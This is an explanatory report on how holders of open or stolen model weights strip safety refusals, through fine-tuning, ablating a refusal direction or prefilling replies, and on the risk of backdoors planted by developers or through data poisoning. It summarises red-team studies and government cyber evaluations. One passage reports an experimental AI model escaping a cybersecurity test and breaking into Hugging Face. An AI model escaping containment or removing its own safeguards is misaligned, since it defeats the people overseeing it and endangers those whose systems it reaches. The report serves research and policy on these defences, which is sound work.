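# Removing safety guardrails from open or stolen AI models, and the risk of backdoors in models from untrusted developers

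## Model weights, safety training and backdoors explained

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, adjusted during training. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to the models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published as files that anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are among the best known.

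Open release lets researchers and smaller companies study and adapt a capable model without asking permission, but it also creates two security problems. First, anyone who has a model's weights can change how it behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Second, anyone who runs a model that someone else trained has to rely on behaviour that nobody can yet fully inspect. The model could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only under a chosen condition.

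### How a model learns to refuse

Today's models consist of layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so a developer who opens the finished file sees only numbers and won't find a rule such as "refuse questions about weapons".

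Training happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge of harmful subjects unless the developer has filtered them out of the data. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a dangerous question, it may well continue with an answer, because the developer has not yet trained it to refuse.

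The later stage, post-training, turns this raw model into a usable assistant. One method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In another, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. When this works, the most probable continuation of a request for help with a chemical weapon is a refusal.

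A refusal is therefore an output like any other, and it comes from the same weights that produce recipes and tax advice. A model that refuses still retains much of what it learned in pretraining, which is one reason refusals are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than an ordinary user can afford, while post-training needs much less computing power. Someone who obtains the weights can skip the expensive pretraining and redo only the post-training.

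### Safeguards outside the model

AI products usually include more than a model. In the same report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. Some of the surrounding software is there for safety. Filters check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block those that look harmful. Monitoring software looks for signs of misuse in a customer's behavior, perhaps over many conversations, and the company can close the account if it finds any. The company can also ask customers to prove who they are before giving them access.

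The word "safeguards" (or "guardrails") covers both these outside measures and the trained refusals. Refusal behavior is part of the weights and is copied with them, while filters, monitors and account bans work only as long as users have to reach the model through the company's computers.

Companies combine these layers because each one can fail. Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and a filter may then catch what the model did not refuse. Filters also miss some misuse, and some kinds are hard to detect even when a monitor covers the whole conversation.

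### Three kinds of access

How many of these layers an ill-intentioned person has to get past depends on the kind of access that person has.

Most people use a model through a company's service, either a chat window or a programming interface that connects the model to other software. They send text and get text back. The weights never leave the company's machines, and every safeguard stays in place.

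Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the service. The customer uploads training examples, the company trains a separate version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the same service. The company still controls the filters, the monitoring and the account, and it can screen the uploaded examples. But the trained refusals are less secure because the customer now influences the training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers in several studies used such services to undo a model's safety behaviour.

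A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so at first they work as the developer intended for anyone who has a copy. But the holder can retrain the model at will, without anyone screening the examples, and can produce a stripped model, one whose trained refusals barely work or don't work at all. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable but trivial for the holder to switch off. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one.

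| Safeguard | Using the company's service | Fine-tuning through the service | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In place, though some prompts defeat them | Weaker if the customer's examples erode them | Present at first; the holder can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The company runs them | The company runs them and can screen training examples too | Only if the holder chooses to run them |
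| Monitoring and account bans | Yes | Yes | None by the developer |
| Repair or withdrawal | The company can do either at any time | The same, including for the customer's version | New versions only; old copies keep working |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, calls an inference provider. A host can add filters and ban customers just as a developer can, but a banned customer can switch to another host or, if they can afford the hardware, download the model and run it themselves.

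The last row of the table matters most for policy, because a mistake in an open release is permanent. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have reversed a release of gpt-oss-120b in this way. That open-weight model came out in August 2025 and had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can make an open model harder to find by taking down the official page or changing the licence, but people who already have copies can go on using and sharing them.

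Safeguards controlled by a model's developer can also obstruct legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but their safeguards prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code. It got around this by using a Chinese open-weight model, which it could download.

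### What counts as a backdoor

Here, a "backdoor" means a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date, a topic or a type of task. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, both in ordinary use and in ordinary tests. The source could be the developer, a single employee, or an outsider who planted material in the training data (a technique known as data poisoning). In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant could write sound software for everyone except one government department, whose programs it would give a weakness that whoever planted the backdoor knows how to exploit.

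Four other things often get the same name.

A security bug, unlike a backdoor, is an accident. The software that runs a model may contain a flaw that lets an intruder into the computer, or the model may write vulnerable code because it learned from vulnerable code. Either can do as much damage as a backdoor, but a developer who hears about the bug normally has good reason to fix it.

Political censorship, by contrast, is deliberate and conditional on the topic, but it usually isn't hidden. Anyone can ask a Chinese model about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and see whether it declines to answer or repeats the official line. Either response shows that the developer has shaped the model's answers to suit a government, and may be a good reason to avoid the model for some purposes, but it isn't evidence of a secret trigger.

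Learned bias is the hardest of the four to tell apart from a backdoor. A model absorbs tendencies from its training data that its developer never chose and may not know about, and these can be hidden and conditional. Suppose a model writes less secure code whenever the request mentions a disfavoured political group. Someone may have trained it to do that. It may also have learned to associate the group with hostile or low-quality text, or safety training on political topics may have had a side effect on the code it writes. The output looks the same in each case. The cases differ only in whether someone intended the behaviour, which can't be read from the weights, so a test can show that the behaviour exists without showing whether it is a backdoor.

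Malicious code in the files packaged with a model is a more familiar kind of attack. A model download often contains supporting files, and some formats for storing weights can carry ordinary program code that runs when the user opens the file. An attacker can hide code there that takes over the computer before the model produces any output. Scanners can search for such code, and newer file formats store only numbers. Neither remedy works against a backdoor in the weights, where the numbers themselves produce the behaviour.

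### Two risks that run in opposite directions

Removing a model's safety guardrails and planting a backdoor in it both involve changing its weights, but the suspect and the target are different. A recipient who removes the guardrails undoes the developer's work to make the model safe, and the harm falls on whomever the recipient then attacks or defrauds. In the case of a backdoor, the suspect is the developer or someone else who handled the model before it reached the recipient, who is the target and may be entirely honest.

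Missing guardrails are also easier to detect than backdoors. Anyone can check whether a model has lost its refusals by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Testing prompts this way can't rule out a backdoor, because a model may behave perfectly on a million prompts only because none of them contained the trigger.

The freedom to examine and retrain the weights makes it possible to remove a model's safety training, but it also gives a wary recipient some means of defence against backdoors that a customer of a closed service lacks. Running the model on one's own computers keeps confidential questions from reaching the developer's servers, but does not remove any behaviour already in the weights. Recipients also lack much of what they would need for a proper check. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which means publishing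 the training data and code too. It lists Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama as open-weight models, but not as open-source ones. Their users can see the weights but cannot fully trace what went into them.

After a developer releases an open model, many other people, often in several countries, tend to modify and republish it. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors, and harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

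Concern about backdoors centres on China because so many of the open models in use come from there. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. On Hugging Face, Qwen models recorded about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Hugging Face compiled these figures, which appear in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba itself gives a total of more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares that total with the Hugging Face numbers for Alibaba's rivals, which overstates Qwen's lead because Alibaba's total includes downloads from other sites.

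Downloads are a rough guide to use. Automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for its entire staff adds only one. Lambert and Brand, who want more investment in open models, acknowledge these weaknesses in *The ATOM Report* (2026). The report followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Other measures also put Chinese models ahead. Seven of the ten models used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited by Hall.

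Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models that people build by adapting existing ones. By February 2026, about 70% of new derivatives started from a Chinese model. A business can therefore depend on Qwen without having chosen it, if a supplier built a product on one of these derivatives and gave it another name.

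## Why safety training can be undone by whoever holds the weights

Most derivatives exist for ordinary reasons, such as changing a released model's weights to make it better at legal drafting or Vietnamese. Anyone who holds the weights can also change them to remove the model's refusals. Researchers group the methods into a few broad families. Further training uses new examples to shift the weights. Editing internal features weakens the part of the model's computation that produces refusals, without teaching the model anything. Run-time manipulation leaves the stored weights alone and interferes with the model's input, its partly written reply or its internal activity while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to withstand further training remained brittle under run-time manipulation, so blocking one route does not block the others.

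### Filters do not travel with the weights

Outside filters are not part of the weights, so whoever holds the weights has to install any they want, and even a well-meaning holder can end up without a working one. Many filters are themselves language models, trained to label requests and replies as safe or harmful, and companies sometimes fine-tune them for a particular field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such guard models (LlamaGuard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian) on entirely harmless data. Granite Guardian did worst, with its refusal rate falling from 85% to zero and all its outputs becoming ambiguous. The researchers attribute this to specialised models concentrating their safety function in a small part of their internal activity, which is efficient but easy to disrupt.

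### Hiding knowledge and lacking it

With the filters gone, only the trained refusals keep a user from what the model learned in pretraining. A recent experiment shows that a refusal hides that knowledge without removing it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP, a public set on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. The models received each question once with its four options and several times without them. Without the options, they refused a substantial share of the questions, Llama much more often than Qwen. With the options, they refused almost none, and they chose the right answer about as often on questions they had refused without the options as on questions they had never refused.

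Inside Llama, the signs of a refusal built up gradually from layer to layer when the model processed an open question that it would go on to refuse. With the multiple-choice version, the model settled on a letter partway through and the refusal never formed. Disabling some of the components that select the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, which suggests that letter selection and refusal compete. The effect was weaker in Qwen.

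The experiment shows that a model's refusal to answer is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer. A score on this kind of multiple-choice test therefore measures what a model knows and provides little evidence about whether its safeguards work. The experiment does not show that either model could guide someone through a dangerous project, because recognising the right option among four is much easier than explaining a procedure.

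Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge unchanged, so a model that never learned much chemistry will still answer a question about chemical weapons badly. But the danger grows as open models become more capable, even if their refusals are no weaker than those of older models. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is why some developers try to keep it out of the training data instead.

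### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the start of a model's reply to a harmful request, rather than the whole reply. They compared pretrained-only and safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained versions nearly always began with a stock refusal phrase. Llama used one of two phrases in 96.1% of its replies, and Gemma used a single phrase in 96.7%.

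The team next compared how two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, predicted each token in a set of harmful answers. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.) They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ more. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Deep into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same text as the other version.

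Simple probability shows how such shallow training can still look successful:

P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can push the left-hand side close to zero by reducing only the first factor on the right. The model then almost never gives the harmful reply in ordinary use, although the second factor may be as high as before safety training.

Another test supported this reading. Qi and colleagues gave the pretrained-only models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful test requests that the models answered instead of refusing fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to teach them to start one. The weakness appears when a reply gets past its opening without a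 refusal. Given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how long that start was.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training stops at the opening of a reply because people who write example answers don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then break off. When training instead scores the model's own replies, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so there is rarely anything later in the reply to penalise.

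*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, and Lyu and colleagues found that after the first few tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, a pretrained model already gives the next token a fairly high probability. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong, so the model learns little from the later words of an example refusal. They proved this for an idealised model whose later predictions are almost certain. In the real models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around one half, so the proof describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that the weights behind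 early tokens also receive more of the training signal, because those tokens influence the prediction of every later one.

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refused after a harmful reply was already under way. In most of the models tested, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10% once the reply was 25 tokens long. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. Several of the researchers worked at ByteDance, and the paper promotes their own remedy, but the decline they measured agrees with the earlier results.

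But safety training does not have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on examples in which a reply starts badly and then returns to a refusal, and the earlier rates of 42% to 57% fell to between 3% and 5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing how training is staged roughly tripled its total effect on harmful text, and that most of the gain persisted well into the reply. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), training a model to reason about safety changed its predictions throughout the reply to a harmful request and barely changed them elsewhere.

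Deeper safety training also has limits. Zhang and colleagues found that models with deeper training still failed, but later in the reply. When the harmful text was already 500 tokens long, about 40% of replies returned to a refusal. Lyu and colleagues showed that a reply can turn harmful even after it begins with a long refusal, and they argue that a model needs to be able to recover at any point. Anyone who holds the weights can also reverse deeper safety training with further training. Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 model with deeper safety training held up better than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data.

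### A compact feature inside the model

Other researchers looked for refusal in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A pattern in those numbers, called a direction, can correspond to a concept such as a language or topic, and the pattern's strength shows how active that concept is.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, one direction in the internal activations largely controlled whether it refused. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing it led the models to answer many harmful requests that they had previously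 refused, while their other abilities changed little. This helps explain how someone who holds the weights can disable refusal without ruining the rest of the model.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) later found several independent directions, rather than one, that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as being dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds of refusal differed clearly, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed most refusals on safety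 grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

Given these findings, the original claim oversimplifies how models work. The security concern largely remains, though, because Joad and colleagues also found a shared core that behaves like a single control.

A second complication is that a model may still represent a request as harmful after its refusals are disabled. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they treated the instructions as harmful. According to the survey of this research in *Minionese* (2026), the internal sign of harm can persist even when a manipulated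 prompt has suppressed the refusal.

Zhang and colleagues used this to build a defence, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity at suitable points. It distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and it worked even on a DeepSeek model that refused relatively little. A company could use such a classifier to block harmful replies on its own service, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it, as with any other filter.

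### Losing refusals by accident

Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on widely used public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave seriously harmful answers to many more of the test requests, although training on deliberately harmful data increased such answers far more. Refusals of requests concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

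Researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer models. The results below all come from models fine-tuned on harmless data and tested on the same benchmark of harmful requests. The teams used different automated judges and criteria, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% to 6% | 24% to 32% |
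| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | under 1% | 12% to 19% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3% to 23% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B | 1.8% | 2% to 3% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 67% to 75% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 64% to 74% |

The effect of fine-tuning varies widely between models. Gemma barely changed, while two models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. The task also matters, as Llama-2 lost far more of its refusals when trained to summarise conversations than when trained on school mathematics. The harshness of the training matters too. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1 also dropped almost 14 percentage points on a general knowledge test, a sign that the training had disturbed more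 than its refusals. A lighter method, which restricts how far the weights can move, left its rate of harmful answers at 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Accidental loss of refusals is therefore a real risk of fine-tuning, but its size in any particular case is hard to predict.

Researchers disagree about why further training can undo safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting, in which new training overwrites old. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other explanations. Some concern the model, for instance that its refusals are shallow or that it tends to revert to what it learned in its much longer pretraining. Others concern the data, for instance that the new examples resemble those used in safety training.

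*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training a model on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, can damage its safety. Safety seems to depend on only a few of the many directions in which a model's billions of weights can change. The paper argues that training on the unrelated task misses these directions at first, but that its path curves towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into these directions grows at least with the square of training time *t*, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Early in training the damage therefore grows as *t*⁴, so doubling the length of training multiplies it by 16.

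That would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail suddenly. The proof assumes the original model matches its developer's aims perfectly, which no real model does. The damage also depends on how strongly the new task is coupled to the sensitive directions, and weak coupling may be why some combinations of model and task show almost no loss.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model has not forgotten how to refuse. After harmless fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusal still rose as Llama processed a harmful request, but the signal for compliance now rose earlier and higher, and so determined the reply. When the team replaced the final layer's activity with that of the original model, the balance between the two signals recovered by 96.9%. They also tested the theory that the damage comes from a few harmful-seeming examples hidden in ordinary data.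 Fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted least with safety reduced the loss of safety in most cases, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in both models, as we would expect if the ability to refuse had survived. Guo and colleagues worked only in English and studied only two families of mid-sized models, so larger models may behave differently.

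### What safety training still achieves

Evidence suggests that safety training works in a model nobody has altered, even though someone who holds the weights can remove it, sometimes without meaning to. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 tests, the pretrained-only versions of Llama and Gemma answered most of the harmful requests, while the safety-trained Llama answered none and the safety-trained Gemma answered 2.1%. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful requests until the researchers intervened.

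Most people use unaltered models. Anyone who relies on a company's chat service gets the version the company chose, and most people who download an open model have no reason to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that the use of open models is hard to track, so the exact share of altered copies in use is unknown. In unaltered models, safety training still prevents a good deal of harm, including casual misuse by people without the skill or determination to alter a model, and dangerous answers to people who mean no harm.

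Safety training is less dependable for an organisation that adapts a model to its own purposes. In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes that the original refusals still work. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them without any visible sign, so the company has to test the finished tutor as well as the original model. If the refusals have weakened, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that an honest company can repair them with few resources, but this does not protect against someone who holds the weights and wants the refusals removed.

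## What models can do once their safeguards are removed, and what harm is on record

Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge, so researchers estimating the danger have to measure how capable the model is as well as how often it answers harmful requests.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply the two measurements to estimate a model's usable dangerous capability:

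usable dangerous capability = accuracy on a proxy test × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The proxy test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the multiple-choice set that Epifantsev and colleagues also used. The safety gap is the difference in a model's usable dangerous capability with and without its safeguards.

Suppose a model gets 60% of the proxy questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its usable dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% but leaves accuracy at 60%, its usable dangerous capability rises to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference, 0.57 − 0.03 = 0.54.

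The proxy stands in for a direct test, which would give the model realistic requests, such as a plea for help with a cyberattack in progress, and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They instead measured compliance on 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and accuracy on the mostly harmless multiple-choice questions in WMDP. To measure accuracy, they checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused.

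A model that knows nothing but complies with 95% of harmful requests still scores about 0.24, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Multiplying accuracy by the compliance rate also assumes that the model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on quiz questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is too high if it isn't. The score doesn't measure whether the model can plan a long project or notice the user's mistakes, or whether the user has the materials and skill to act on the answers. A score of 0.57 is therefore useful mainly for comparing models and shouldn't be read as a 57% probability.

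The team, from the non-profit FAR.AI, compared five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion. The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. Compliance with harmful requests rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% after removal. If the smallest and largest Llama models both reached 95% compliance, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give them scores of about 0.52 and 0.81.

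Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the safety gap grew with model size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. A developer who tests only the version that refuses will therefore get similarly low scores for small and large models, although the large ones are more dangerous once their safeguards are removed. At the time of writing, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models without safeguards.

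Removing a model's safeguards can make the model worse. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models. Editing the internal feature that controls refusal had almost no effect on the quality of answers.

One Llama model with 70 billion weights complied far more often than the others before anyone altered it. This makes its safety gap smaller but hardly makes the model safer, because a small gap is reassuring only if the model also scores low after its safeguards are removed.

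### Tests across many models

Dombrowski and colleagues studied two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. In a larger study in 2026, researchers led by FAR.AI and the University of Waterloo in Canada built a standard set of simulated attacks and ran it on 21 of the most popular open-weight models. They got past the safeguards of all 21, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concluded that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe when someone chooses to modify it.

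The result held for all 21 models, so the earlier findings were probably not limited to Llama and Qwen. The models may still have differed in how easy they were to alter and how dangerous they were afterwards. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and that open models remain essential to research and accountability.

OpenAI ran a harsher test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to stop refusing requests and to get better at relevant tasks, as a well-funded attacker might. The altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its own "High" risk threshold in both fields. It scored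 slightly higher than other open models on some of the biology tests, but on most of them at least one existing open model scored nearly as well.

OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with other open models is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from models and tools already available. By this argument, a release adds little risk if attackers can already download something nearly as good.

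The argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker when developers repeat it, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass the test and still add up to a large increase in danger. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly avoids this problem because it uses a threshold that doesn't change with each release. But OpenAI set that threshold itself and ran the tests on a product it wanted to publish.

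### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing firm formerly called Zhipu AI, released two open models in the summer of 2026 that tested these arguments. It published the weights of one of them, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated it within weeks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in cybersecurity skills.

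GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent. Publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals, often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on flawed software and weren't framed as openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison and less often than the other Chinese ones.

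CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, by planting malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. The model withstood CAISI's own automated attacks longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones.

All these tests used the model with its trained refusals intact. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone who runs it on their own hardware can remove the refusals.

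Z.ai announced the next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners had access. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, but wrote in the documentation published with the weights that the skills developed faster than expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

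Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and publicly gave safety as its reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing this, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The same article reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. When the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, only the trained refusals were built into the download. Axios reported that Z.ai had already acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

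### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Several organisations have measured how well GLM-5.3 turns a software flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit. One common test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. The model is given a flawed version of the engine and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

Z.ai reported that its models' scores on this test rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled from the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

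Comparisons with American models vary more. The table combines Z.ai's figures, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, with those of CAISI and Anthropic, which *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets side by side. The last row gives results from Irregular, an AI security research firm, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos is Anthropic's line of models for vetted cybersecurity users.

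| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of building exploits | 9.4% | Best American score: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, share of attempts that gave a complete exploit | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
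| Anthropic | 100 tasks that require taking over a program's execution | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate, similar test |

Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look almost level with the best American models, while CAISI's put it well behind. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was already five months old when Anthropic published its analysis in late September. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American systems available and estimated that it was about four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the lag at six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A model four to seven months behind the leaders should perform much like a leading model from five months earlier.

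The 12% and 14% in Anthropic's test are 50 and 56 successes, each out of 410 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance. On the 100 takeover tasks, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, so GLM-5.3's 4% was a real change, though from a very low base.

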